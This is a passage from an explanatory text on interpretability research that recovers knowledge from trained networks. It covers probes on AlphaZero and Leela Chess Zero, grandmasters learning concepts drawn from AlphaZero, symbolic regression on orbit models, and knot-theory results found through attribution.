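T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (February 2026) looked for the same curve in open models. Gemma 2 9B predicted 78% of line breaks correctly and Qwen3-8B 63%. Size alone did not determine accuracy, since Pythia-410m scored 64% and the larger GPT-2 XL only 20%. T-Tech suggests the training text matters more. In the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama and Pythia models it examined, three dimensions captured at least 94% of the variation between average activations. The signal peaked in later layers than it did in Haiku.

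These results show that the curved representation is common, but they don't establish that the other models use it as Haiku does. T-Tech used probes and did not change any activations. Every line in its test was also 150 characters wide, so the experiment could not show whether attention heads compare the count with different line widths.

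## Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

The language models in the last section learned to add and count from text that people wrote, and the researchers who studied them could already do both. DeepMind gave AlphaZero only the rules of chess and had it learn by playing against itself. It became much stronger than any human player, so its network might contain chess knowledge that no person has.

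AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, visiting the promising ones more often, and AlphaZero normally plays the move visited most. Training adjusts the network to predict the result of the game and how often the search visited each move. The network thus learns to approximate the search's results in a single pass.

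### Human concepts in a self-taught network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used probes to look for concepts that chess players already know. They treated a concept as a function that gives each position a number. Some of these functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote formulas for king safety, mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and other properties. The researchers wrote another 116, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

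For each concept, they trained a linear probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on positions it had not seen. They repeated this at each of the network's 20 main layers, using copies of the network saved over a million training steps. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and on an untrained network, so any improvement over these had to come from what the network had learned.

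Probes detected many of the concepts, including whether a player was in check, could capture the enemy queen, or faced checkmate on the opponent's next move. Their accuracy often stayed low until about training step 32,000 and then rose quickly. In the trained network, it typically increased over the first ten layers and then levelled off. In an earlier and longer version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that a probe on the tenth layer predicted Stockfish's overall score with a fit above 0.75 out of 1.

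The researchers also tried to predict the network's estimate of a game's result from a few concepts, to see which ones mattered at each stage of training. Material, the total value of the pieces, had an effect by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility became important only around step 32,000. By step 128,000, the relative values of the pieces were close to those beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen.

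Before seeing these results, Kramnik reached a similar account by studying games between saved copies of AlphaZero. The copy from training step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000, which evaluated material poorly in complex positions. The next copies differed mainly in how well they evaluated king safety.

AlphaZero's range of first moves narrowed during training, whereas the range in human games widened over time. At the start of training, all 20 possible first moves were about equally likely. By the end, the spread of probabilities was equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. In recorded human games, the same measure rose from about 1.3 before 1800 to 3.7 in the late twentieth century. AlphaZero's preferences also depended on the random starting weights. In one well-known opening, Black has two replies that experts consider equally good. Two training runs gave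 one reply a probability of about 90%, and two others gave nearly as much to the other reply. A preference found in one trained network may therefore come from that run's starting weights rather than from the game itself.

### Where the probes failed

Some probes scored near zero at every layer. Many of the hardest concepts to find concerned pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. Other concepts, including Stockfish's measures of threats and of imbalance between the two sides' pieces, were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information and then discards it, or encodes it in a form a linear probe cannot read.

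The probe may also be at fault. To avoid overfitting, the researchers limited each probe to a small share of a layer's 16,384 activations. Suppose the network has a unit for each square that activates when a queen on that square can be captured. A probe that uses only a few activations might include the units for the squares where queens are most often lost and miss the rest, even though the network represents every case.

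High scores are also ambiguous, because the probe may have found a different property that usually accompanies the concept. This is hard to test by changing the position, because changing one concept can change the other. For example, if a queen is shielding its own king from attack, it cannot move out of danger without exposing the king to check.

The probe for Stockfish's overall score made some of its largest errors on 12 positions that it rated much more favourably for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because the engine searches further whenever pieces are being exchanged. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to allow for the next capture. This was early evidence that the network itself looks ahead to some extent.

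The later layers remained largely unexplained. Testing for the listed human concepts revealed little new in them, and when the researchers broke the layers' activations into patterns without using human labels, they could not interpret most of the patterns. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) describe something similar in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They call the deeper representations "alien", though the network could also have finished using the familiar concepts by then.

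### Finding a concept nobody has named

A probe can only test for a concept chosen in advance. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that did not have to be named first. In the paper, M is machine knowledge and H is human knowledge. Probes explore the overlap, M∩H, while this study targeted M−H, the knowledge found only in machines, which includes new ways of combining familiar ideas. The paper's example is move 37 of the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised Lee and the commentators.

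The researchers first checked whether AlphaZero's games contained anything that grandmasters' games lacked. They ran 17,184 positions from each through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions in the activations. At layer 19, AlphaZero's positions had 8,269 and the grandmasters' had 7,857. At layer 23, which helps choose the move, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The counts for the raw boards were nearly equal (728 and 730), so a greater variety of positions does not seem to explain the difference. An extra direction may not represent useful knowledge, however, so the researchers used the counts mainly to decide which layers to search.

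The researchers looked for interesting positions by comparing two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart, enough for the stronger to score about 61% against the weaker. Where the two chose different moves, the stronger version had probably learned something late in training.

For each position, the search supplies a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it considers worse. The researchers assumed that a concept is a direction in the activations, and that the preferred line keeps more of the concept present than a rejected line does. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, they look for the vector v that solves:

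*minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t*

Minimising the sum of absolute values sets most entries of v to zero, so the concept uses few activations. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one. A vector of all zeros also satisfies the conditions as written, so in practice the preferred line has to score higher by some margin.

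Suppose there are only three activations and the margin is 1. After one move, the preferred line's activations exceed the rejected line's by 2, 1 and 0. After two moves, the differences are 2, −1 and 3. The best vector is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a difference of exactly 1 both times. It gives no weight to the second activation, which is higher for the rejected line after two moves, or to the third, which is the same for both lines after one move.

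The real vectors at layer 19 have 16,384 entries, so one pair of lines would leave many possible answers. Schut and colleagues therefore added rejected lines that branch off after the first move, the second move and so on, each with its own conditions. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They skipped pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary.

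### Teachable and new

This procedure produces many vectors, including some that apply to only one position and others that represent ideas players already know. Two filters removed most of them.

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers collected other positions, called prototypes, in which the vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished network on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to match the finished network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

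Students learned faster from the prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play training. The test positions were new to them, so they could not have succeeded by memorising moves. But students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. The prototypes may simply be better training examples in general, so not all of the improvement is evidence of a specific concept.

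The second filter compares each vector with AlphaZero's games and with human games. The researchers used singular value decomposition to rank the directions in the activations for each set of games. They then approximated the vector using the top k human directions, and again using the top k AlphaZero directions. The novelty score is the error with the human directions minus the error with the AlphaZero directions. A vector passed only if AlphaZero's directions fitted it better for every k they tried.

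The first filter removed 97.6% of the concepts and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every thousand candidates. "New" has a narrow meaning here, because an idea that players understand but rarely get to use might also pass. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly a matter of judgement. They chose a numerical test to avoid arguing over descriptions, and they point out that any description in words would make a new concept sound like existing ones.

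### Four grandmasters

Four top grandmasters, whom the study describes as current and former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Grandmaster is the highest title in chess, and these players ranked in the top 0.004% worldwide. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. The player chose a move in each puzzle without help.
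2. The player studied the same puzzles together with the lines AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The player chose moves in new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told players which puzzles shared a concept. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
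| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

The players called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and described some moves as "something new" or "not natural". One found the positions "very complicated" and said it wasn't easy to understand what to do. After seeing the solution to another puzzle, a player called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

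In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves it to g5 instead. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. White now has the position the grandmaster wanted, except that Black's pawn is on h6, which leaves Black's king more exposed. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White gets no immediate attack and continues to develop the other pieces. White stands better after the sacrifice, but would be losing if the pawn were not on h6.

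Players have long known how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, though they usually sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain. Provoking a small weakness to justify a long-term queen sacrifice appears to be unfamiliar. In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, often by improving the position of one's own pieces. One grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying the concept and two of four afterwards.

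### What the players may have learned

The players could not have improved by remembering the answers, since the final puzzles were new. But they may have learned more generally that the best moves in these puzzles are quiet and surprising, and that the obvious move is usually wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that such a hint should affect players at this level less than weaker players because they already look for unusual ideas routinely. They consider the size of the effect unclear.

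A control group could help settle the question. The student networks had one, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the grandmasters did not. If half the players had studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the tested concepts, a general habit would have helped both groups, while learning a particular concept would have helped only one. Overthinking or chance differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles could also have affected the scores, and each player had only four puzzles per concept at each stage.

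Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error seems too small. Scores rose on 8 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, so the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3. A gain of 0.85 would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests. If we count only the direction of each change, ten coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 2 about one time in nine. Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept and ask for a larger trial.

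The scoring also measures agreement with AlphaZero rather than success in games. The concept vectors come from lines that AlphaZero's search prefers, the prototypes are positions where the vectors fit, and the correct answers are AlphaZero's moves. Since AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, agreeing with it more often should usually mean playing better, though a player could lose points for a different move that is just as good.

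Nobody stated any of the concepts as a rule. The method produces a vector and a set of examples. The authors wrote the descriptions themselves and warn that these may not capture the concepts fully. They also admit that what their two example puzzles have in common may not be immediately clear. They built a graph linking the vector to known concepts and found connections to space and to recapturing pieces. These connections are useful clues, but a player could not choose a move from them.

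Schut and colleagues defend teaching by example. Chess coaches often teach this way, using sets of puzzles on a single theme, and it avoids relying on an explanation that might be wrong. The method works only if learners can find the common idea themselves, so the study recruited players at the limit of human knowledge.

The vector is a short description in that a few nonzero entries apply to many positions, but only AlphaZero's network can use it, because a person has no access to the activations it multiplies. The modular addition rule, by contrast, could be written out and checked by hand. We have good evidence that people learned something useful from the network, but much less evidence about what they learned. The teaching tests also leave open whether AlphaZero itself relies on the vector when it chooses a move. Ablating the vector's direction and observing how the moves change would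 test that more directly.

### A procedure as well as patterns

Strong human players recognise patterns, but they also calculate sequences of moves, such as a move that forces a particular reply and then allows checkmate. AlphaZero's search explicitly calculates such sequences. Its network might do some of this too, or it might only recognise positions in which certain moves tend to work.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off its search to examine the network alone. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats tokens. Each square has its own activations, so researchers can look for signs of a future move in the activations of the squares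 it would involve.

To find positions that require calculation, they started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself failed. About 22,500 remained. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

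The researchers tested this by activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed board into a run on the original. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the right first move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, would lower it to about 37%.

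One attention head in layer 12 of Leela often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues set only the value that controls this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network. In over 10% of puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in the probability of the correct move. Removing all 4,095 of the head's other connections had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move, and Leela seems to use them to compute what a piece could do from its future square. A simple probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy.

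These results show that Leela's network carries out part of a procedure, in which it represents a later move and uses it to choose an earlier one. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In 83% of the puzzles, Black's reply lands on the same square as White's first move, usually because Black captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. It is also unclear why the square of Black's reply mattered less than the square of the third move.

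A full search compares alternative lines rather than following only one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the same network processes positions up to seven moves ahead, along more than one line. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) report in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the network can also find the right move and then choose another. They applied Leela's final move-choosing step to the activations at earlier layers to see what the network would play if it stopped there. Using the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they selected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the solution was the top choice at some middle layer but not at the end, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

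The look-ahead still worked in these positions. The square of the third move still mattered, though the effects were somewhat smaller, and probes could still decode the future moves. But the preference in the late layers had shifted toward safer play. The right move involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations against this preference, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Safe moves are usually sensible, so the network has probably learned a general rule that overrides its calculation in some of the exceptions.

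This is a reason to extract concepts from AlphaZero's search as well as its network, as Schut and colleagues did. AlphaZero's network has a different design and may not share Leela's bias, but a network's middle layers can find a sacrifice that its final output doesn't rank first. Leela's estimate of the result was also better for the discarded move than for the chosen one in 97% of cases, so a search that tries both moves has a good chance of recovering the discarded one.

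## Formulas drawn from networks trained on orbits and knots

The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts through examples, and nobody could state the concepts as rules. Physicists and mathematicians already have names for many of the quantities they feed into a network, so they can hope to get a formula out of it. One tool is symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits given inputs and outputs. Researchers can apply it to a whole network or to one part of it by recording the outputs for many inputs.

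### Newton's law from thirty years of motion

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, tried this on a well-known law. They took the motions of 31 bodies from a NASA database: the Sun, the planets, and every moon heavier than 10^18 kilograms. The records run from January 1980 to January 2013 in half-hour steps. They trained on the first 30 years and validated on the last three.

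Their model is a graph network, which treats the bodies as points and joins each of the 465 pairs by an edge. One small neural network, the edge function, handles every pair. Its inputs are the displacement between the two bodies and one trainable number for each body, and its output is a vector. The rest of the model is fixed arithmetic:

1. Compute the vector for one body in a pair, and give the other body the same vector reversed.
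2. Add up all the vectors that act on a body.
3. Divide the total by the body's trainable number to get its acceleration.

Reversing the vector builds in Newton's third law, that forces come in equal and opposite pairs. The division builds in his second law, F = ma. Together they make the vector act as a force and the trainable number as a mass. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had earlier read a graph network's messages as forces. The model's design also requires that forces act between pairs and depend only on relative positions, and random rotations of the training data encouraged it to treat all directions alike. The model has to learn how the force depends on distance and mass. It also has to learn the masses themselves, except that the Sun's number is fixed at 1 to set the scale.

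Training adjusted the masses along with the network's weights. The trained model predicted accelerations with an error of about 0.2%, and its mass estimates were off by 9.1% on average. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly affect any others in the data, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but resists it in proportion, so its mass cancels out of its own motion and can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies.

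Lemos and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on the edge function alone, using 500 examples of its inputs and outputs. Their program, PySR, combined the inputs by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It tested over a hundred million formulas and scored the leading candidates by how much accuracy each gained for its extra complexity. The winner was:

**F** = −G · M₁ · M₂ · **r** / r³

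Here **r** is the displacement and r is its length, so the force falls with the square of the distance. This is Newton's law of gravitation, and the search also found a value for the constant G close to the true one.

When the researchers replaced the edge function with the formula and refitted the masses, the average error fell to 1.6%. With these masses, the formula predicted the last three years as well as Newton's law with the true masses, whereas the network's orbits had drifted off after several months. The formula therefore describes the solar system better than it describes the network it came from. Craven and Shavlik judged their decision trees by fidelity, meaning how closely they matched the network, and the formula's improvement over the network would lower its score on that measure.

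Lemos and colleagues stress that the method worked only because of what they built into the model, which required already knowing Newton's second and third laws. But the method can also find new formulas. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes an earlier application to a detailed simulation of dark matter, which produced a formula for predicting the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures.

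### A transformer that predicts orbits

A general-purpose network has no component designed to represent a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The model received positions as tokens, with each coordinate divided into 7,000 bins, and learned to predict the next position.

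The network's predictions had a fit above 0.9999 out of 1 on solar systems absent from training. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,100 times smaller.

To find out whether the model had also learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some functions over others when the data are too few to decide. The probe does not look inside the network, unlike the linear probes in earlier sections. It has three steps:

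1. Make up many small datasets in which the answers depend only on the state of the system. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Train a separate copy of the model further on each dataset, which is known as fine-tuning.
3. Give the copies new inputs, and check whether they answer alike for similar states and differently for different ones.

In a simpler task from the same paper, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and each token moves it right, moves it left or leaves it in place. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. If a dataset assigns 0 or 1 to each position at random, a copy that tracks the position will give both sequences the same answer, whatever the assignment. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal positions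 alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart.

For orbits, the researchers used 100 datasets of 100 examples and compared the copies with an "oracle" that received the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

A model can score low on this probe and still have learned something useful about the state. Vafa and colleagues also tested transformers on the board game Othello. A model trained on game records scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike, no better than an untrained network's 0.71. Yet when both had to learn which player had more pieces, the trained model reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%. Across five network designs, however, better probe scores correlated with better results on such tasks. The Othello models seemed to group together boards that allow the same legal moves, which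 is enough to predict the next move.

### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the orbit model to predict the strength of the force on a planet, then ran PySR on its predictions. In these simulations the planets do not pull on each other, so their orbits contain no information about their masses. The researchers therefore added two true force values from every test system to the fine-tuning data, so that within each system the model only had to account for distance.

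They repeated the search on five random samples, which they call galaxies, and got five formulas. The true law is m₁·m₂/r², up to a constant.

| Sample | Recovered formula |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the formulas contains both masses, and three leave out the distance. A simple model that received the true state and averaged the two most similar examples did much better. PySR recovered Newton's law from this model's predictions all five times, so it could have found the law if the transformer's predictions had followed it.

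Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which seems too strong. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, which computes the same function whichever points the researchers pick. PySR always returns a formula, and here it could use sines, cosines and exponentials. More likely, no short formula fits the predictions as a whole, so each search returned one that happened to fit its sample.

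A second model, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, did no better. Its formula was m₁/e^r. Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also mostly failed when given a planet's positions and ten force values and asked to fill in the other 440. The prompt did not identify the values as forces. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### Kepler's rule or Newton's

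The tokens may be part of the trouble. Each of the 7,000 bins has its own learned vector that starts out random, so the model has to learn that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on these vectors in the published model and recovered the coordinates with a fit of only 0.86. Points on a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. An inaccurate distance makes it hard to compute a force that depends on the square of that distance. In a smaller experiment with sine waves, their fitted formula implies that halving the number of bins cuts the unexplained part of the coordinate by a factor of about 2.5, a slightly larger reduction than doubling the data gives.

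Liu and colleagues next gave a transformer the coordinates directly as numbers. Small errors build up when such a model predicts from its own earlier predictions, so the team added random noise to the inputs during training. With the right amount of noise, this model predicted orbits better than the best token-based model at every training set size.

The rule it learned depended on how many past positions it could use:

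| Past positions available | Fit of probes for force | Fit of probes for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the transformer represents the size and shape of the ellipse, as Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. It can then predict the next position by continuing the curve. With only two positions it cannot work out the ellipse so easily, but it can take a Newtonian step:

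*next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²*

Suppose a planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, with the star's pull set to 1 and a time step of 0.2. If the planet is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step earlier, its acceleration is (−1, 0), and the formula gives its next position as (0.9799, 0.1987). The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

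Restricting the model to two positions works partly because every star in this dataset has the same mass. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its star pulls. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars' masses vary tenfold, so a model would need at least a third position to tell a heavy star from a light one.

Kepler's ellipses are also a rule rather than a list of stored orbits, and they predicted better here because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Newton's law had little advantage in either simulated dataset, because the planets did not pull on one another and every orbit was an exact ellipse. In the real solar system, which Lemos and colleagues used, moons and planets pull on one another, and ellipses are only approximate. Newton's law would be more useful for predicting situations absent from the training data, such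 as two heavy planets passing close together.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the usual limit of probes, which can find only quantities that researchers already know to look for.

### Can fine-tuning erase a rule?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the inductive bias probe because fine-tuning changes the weights, so a poor result afterwards may be weak evidence about the original network. They repeated the orbit experiment and found that fine-tuning greatly altered the activations in the later layers. The network reduced its loss by relying on quantities that stay constant, such as mass, and discarding those that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance.

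Researchers kept the network's weights fixed and trained a linear probe on its activations. The probe's output had a correlation above 0.90 with the inverse-square law, even on systems outside the range of the training data. With methods that adapt the network, the correlation could fall to about 0.05.

They also ran symbolic regression on the outputs of such probes. For a network trained to predict a turbulent gas, this gave an internal energy of 1.48 times the pressure, close to the correct factor of 1.5. Pressure was one of the network's inputs, which makes this an easier test than gravity. For a simulated supernova, the network predicted badly and the linear probe failed, but full fine-tuning still gave fairly accurate energies. Fine-tuning can therefore add knowledge to a network as well as remove it.

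This result is compatible with the poor map of positions that Liu and colleagues found, because they examined the vectors that enter the transformer, and later layers could represent the positions more precisely. Part of the original criticism still applies. Vafa and colleagues tested behaviour because a linear probe may recover several different descriptions of a system from the same activations, without showing which one the network uses. If a probe can read a force from the activations but the network does not apply that force to a new task after some training, the network's grasp of gravitation is not much like a physicist's.

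### From knots to the natural slope

Researchers studying orbits knew which law to look for. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) used a network to look for a relation that mathematicians did not yet know.

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is moved or stretched, as long as it isn't cut. One invariant, the signature, is an even whole number that comes from algebra, while others come from geometry. For most knots, the space around the loop has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, that is unique to the knot and has definite measurements such as volume. Nobody knew of a connection between this geometry and the signature.

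DeepMind researchers and their mathematician colleagues generated about 2.7 million knots and computed around a dozen geometric measurements for each. They trained a plain network with three hidden layers of 300 units to predict the signature from these measurements. It was right for 78% of held-out knots, compared with a baseline of 25%, and was never off by more than 2, the gap between one possible signature and the next. The geometry therefore had to contain information about the signature.

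To find out which measurements mattered, they used attribution, a family of methods that trace a network's output back to its inputs. Their version asks how much the loss changes when one input changes slightly, and averages the size of that effect over all the knots:

*importance of input i = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ|*

Three numbers stood out, and a new network trained on only these three was as accurate as the original. They describe a tube around the knot, thickened until it touches itself. Cut open and laid flat, the tube's surface is a parallelogram. One side runs along the knot, and its length, λ, is the first number. The other side, μ, goes once around the tube. Because μ may be slanted, mathematicians write it as a complex number, whose real and imaginary parts are the other two numbers.

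When the mathematicians considered these quantities together, they saw that one combination had a geometric meaning. They called it the natural slope:

*slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ · Re(μ) / |μ|²*

A path that starts on a loop around the tube and runs straight along the knot, at right angles to the loop, may return to the loop at a different point because it drifts around the tube on the way. The slope measures this drift in turns, and it is zero if the parallelogram is a rectangle.

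Half the slope turns out to be close to the signature. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give the measurements for two examples:

| Knot | λ | μ | Slope | Half the slope | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6₁ (stevedore knot) | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02i | 1.83 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51i | −18.61 | −9.30 | −8 |

A linear model that used only the slope predicted 78% of signatures correctly, the same share as the network predicted from all the measurements.

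### A conjecture that failed

The remaining task was to say how far apart the two quantities can be. The first conjecture was that the gap is at most proportional to the knot's volume, plus a constant. With σ for the signature:

*|2σ − slope| < c₁ · volume + c₂*

Several large datasets supported this, but the mathematicians suspected that certain heavily twisted knots, made by closing braids, might violate it. They generated about 36,000 of these knots and found counterexamples.

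*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* explains why. Adding q full twists to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction changes the slope by about −9q for large q, but changes twice the signature by only about −8q. The gap between them therefore grows with every twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. With two strands, the slope and twice the signature both change by about −4q, so the gap does not keep growing. A census of ordinary knots contains few examples twisted enough to expose the problem.

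Heavy twisting also creates a very short loop in the surrounding space. Another measurement, the injectivity radius, detects this. It is roughly the radius of the largest ball that fits into the narrowest part of the space outside the tube. Adding it to the bound gave a statement that the mathematicians could prove for every hyperbolic knot:

*|2σ − slope| ≤ c · volume / (injectivity radius)³*

Davies and colleagues give examples showing that c must be at least 0.234, and they suggest that 0.3 may be enough. They also proved a version that leaves out the injectivity radius and instead corrects the slope for each short loop that links with the knot an odd number of times. The proof builds a surface whose edge is the knot, limits how complicated the surface has to be, and uses an older theorem to calculate the signature from it.

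### What the network contributed

The network showed that a relation existed, and attribution narrowed a dozen measurements to the three that mattered. The researchers then found the formula themselves by looking at the data, without analysing the hidden layers. They combined the three measurements into the slope, stated the conjecture, thought of where it might fail, repaired it and proved the result.

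*Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (Davis, 2021), a review of the *Nature* paper, argues that conventional statistics would probably have worked as well. The problem had millions of examples and only about twelve inputs, of which three mattered. Neural networks are most useful when there are many low-level inputs, such as the pixels of an image, and no small subset of them is enough. Davis also objects to the phrase "guiding intuition", because the network showed only that some features seemed important, which is not what mathematicians mean by "intuition".

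The criticism of the method seems right, because the slope is a short formula in three variables and symbolic regression might have found it directly from the data. The theorem would still be new, though, and the relation had gone unnoticed in a well-studied field. Mathematicians can now also get new results from AI without interpreting a network's weights, because the systems of 2026 write out proofs themselves.

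Davis gives the network more credit for the *Nature* paper's other result, which concerns symmetric groups. A symmetric group consists of all the ways to reorder a set of objects. Any two reorderings determine a polynomial and a graph, which can have hundreds of thousands of points. A conjecture then about 40 years old holds that the graph alone determines the polynomial. Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial from the graph, and attribution showed that the network relied unusually often on edges of one type. The graphs didn't label edge types, and the mathematicians had not expected this type to matter.

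Following up the clue, the researchers found a way to split each graph into two parts and proved that a formula gives the polynomial from those parts. The proof covers one particular split, and finding it requires information that the graph alone does not contain. If the formula works for every split of this kind, the old conjecture is true for symmetric groups. They checked by computer whether it does for about three million graphs and found no exception.

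## Biological models and a proposed marker of Alzheimer's disease

The knot researchers gave their network a dozen measurements that mathematicians already understood, but biologists often have only a sequence, such as the chain of amino acids in a protein or the long string of four chemical letters in a genome. Even experts struggle to read these sequences directly, as Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) points out for DNA. Networks trained on millions of them learn to predict missing pieces well, so they must use regularities in the sequences, perhaps including some that biologists have missed.

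Finding such regularities by hand is slow. To identify a motif, a short pattern that performs some function, biologists must find protein regions that share the function and align their sequences. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one standard database held only about 350 motifs in 2025. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, describe the alternative as "studying the model to study the biology".

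### Matching features to known biology

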